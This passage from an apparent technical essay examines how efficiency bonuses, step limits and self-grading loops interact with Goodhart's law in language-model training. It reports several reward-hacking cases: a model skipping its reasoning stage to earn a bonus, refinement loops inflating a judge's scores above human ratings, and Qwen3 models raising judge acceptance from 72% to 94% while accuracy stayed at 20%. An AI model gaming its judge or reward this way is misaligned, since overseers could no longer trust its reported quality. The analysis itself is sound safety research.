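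The proof assumes a finite environment and a correct upper limit, θ, on the angle. The rule may offer no protection if the true angle is larger than θ, and it stops training too soon if the true angle is much smaller. Applying the rule also requires the frequencies, which are impractical to compute exactly for a language model because every partial text is a separate situation.

A designer using an efficiency bonus can usually do something simpler, which is to measure accuracy on tasks outside the training set and stop training when it starts to fall. The runs by Lee and colleagues that later collapsed were still accurate at step 400, so this check would have saved a useful model. The geometry also assumes that training raises the average reward. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can favour short answers even when they earn less on average, and the angle between the rewards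 doesn't account for that.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. Efficiency bonuses provide an example of each:

| Effect | What breaks the link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | A policy rewarded for average gain stops after a lucky first step, whether or not the work is finished. |
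| Extremal | Optimisation leaves the range where the proxy tracked the goal | A brevity bonus first removes padding and then makes the model's reasoning collapse. |
| Causal | The designer's own intervention | Easy questions have short correct answers, but a tight token cap doesn't make hard questions easy. |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals | AutoThink's model earns the bonus for skipping its reasoning stage and reasons in the answer instead. |

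*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. The runs that looked successful at step 400 fit that description.

The causal effect can also make answers too long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which informative answers tend to be both better and longer, so a reward model learns to favour length. Training then produces longer answers that are no better. The same paper reserves the label "adversarial" for policies that actively manipulate the proxy. AutoThink's model fits that label only loosely, since training could have reinforced misplaced reasoning without the model having any aim of its own.

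A policy that can't judge its drafts will use the same number of steps on every task even if its reward is perfect, so some of the failures aren't Goodhart effects.

The size of the proxy's possible errors also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the frequency of extreme errors determines whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful. A fixed penalty on a limited number of steps can be wrong only by a limited amount, but a sum of step scores has no such limit, which is how worthless steps received so much reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

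### When more refinement means more exploitation

If the judge is flawed, designers have a reason to limit steps even when they don't need to save time or compute. The hardest of the three tasks starts at a quality of 0.2, and each step closes 40% of the remaining gap to 1. Suppose each step also has a 5% chance of producing a version that the judge scores as perfect although its quality is only 0.2, and that the system keeps this version from then on. Expected quality peaks at 0.771 after five steps, then falls to 0.676 after ten and 0.487 after twenty. With a perfect judge, it would keep rising.

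*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in older models. GPT-3.5 edited college application essays five times, and a second copy of the model scored each version and suggested changes. Human raters scored the essays against the same written criteria. The model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only criteria on which both human and model scores kept improving. On the others, human scores levelled off after one edit or fell in the last few, so stopping after one or two edits would have lost little.

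The gap was smaller for GPT-4, and the human scores for its essays were rising again by the end. The gap was clear when the author and the judge had access to the same number of earlier rounds, but statistically insignificant when the numbers differed. A judge with access to only the current essay gave scores close to the human ones. Having a fresh copy of the model score each version might therefore work as well as limiting the edits, and would still allow helpful edits.

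*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) considers long-running agents that grade their own work, and treats an agent's judgment that it has finished as another proxy the agent can exploit. A step limit at least ends the loop without relying on that judgment.

A limit restricts how far a system can search for the judge's mistakes. If 2% of drafts contain an error that the judge rewards, a system that picks the highest-scoring of five drafts has about a 10% chance of finding one, compared with 64% for fifty drafts. But Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a small change is enough to reach a nearby exploit. In one case, a single revision to a system's instructions raised the judge's acceptance rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not make the system more precise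 at identifying defects.

Limiting the steps in each attempt also doesn't stop a policy from learning to exploit the judge over many attempts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models against their own judgements of school mathematics answers, with their reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%.

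The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, as Zhou notes, so an accurate model has few chances to exploit its judge. Pressure to be brief can create more of them by lowering accuracy. If an efficiency bonus lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, the largest possible gap grows from 10 percentage points to 40.
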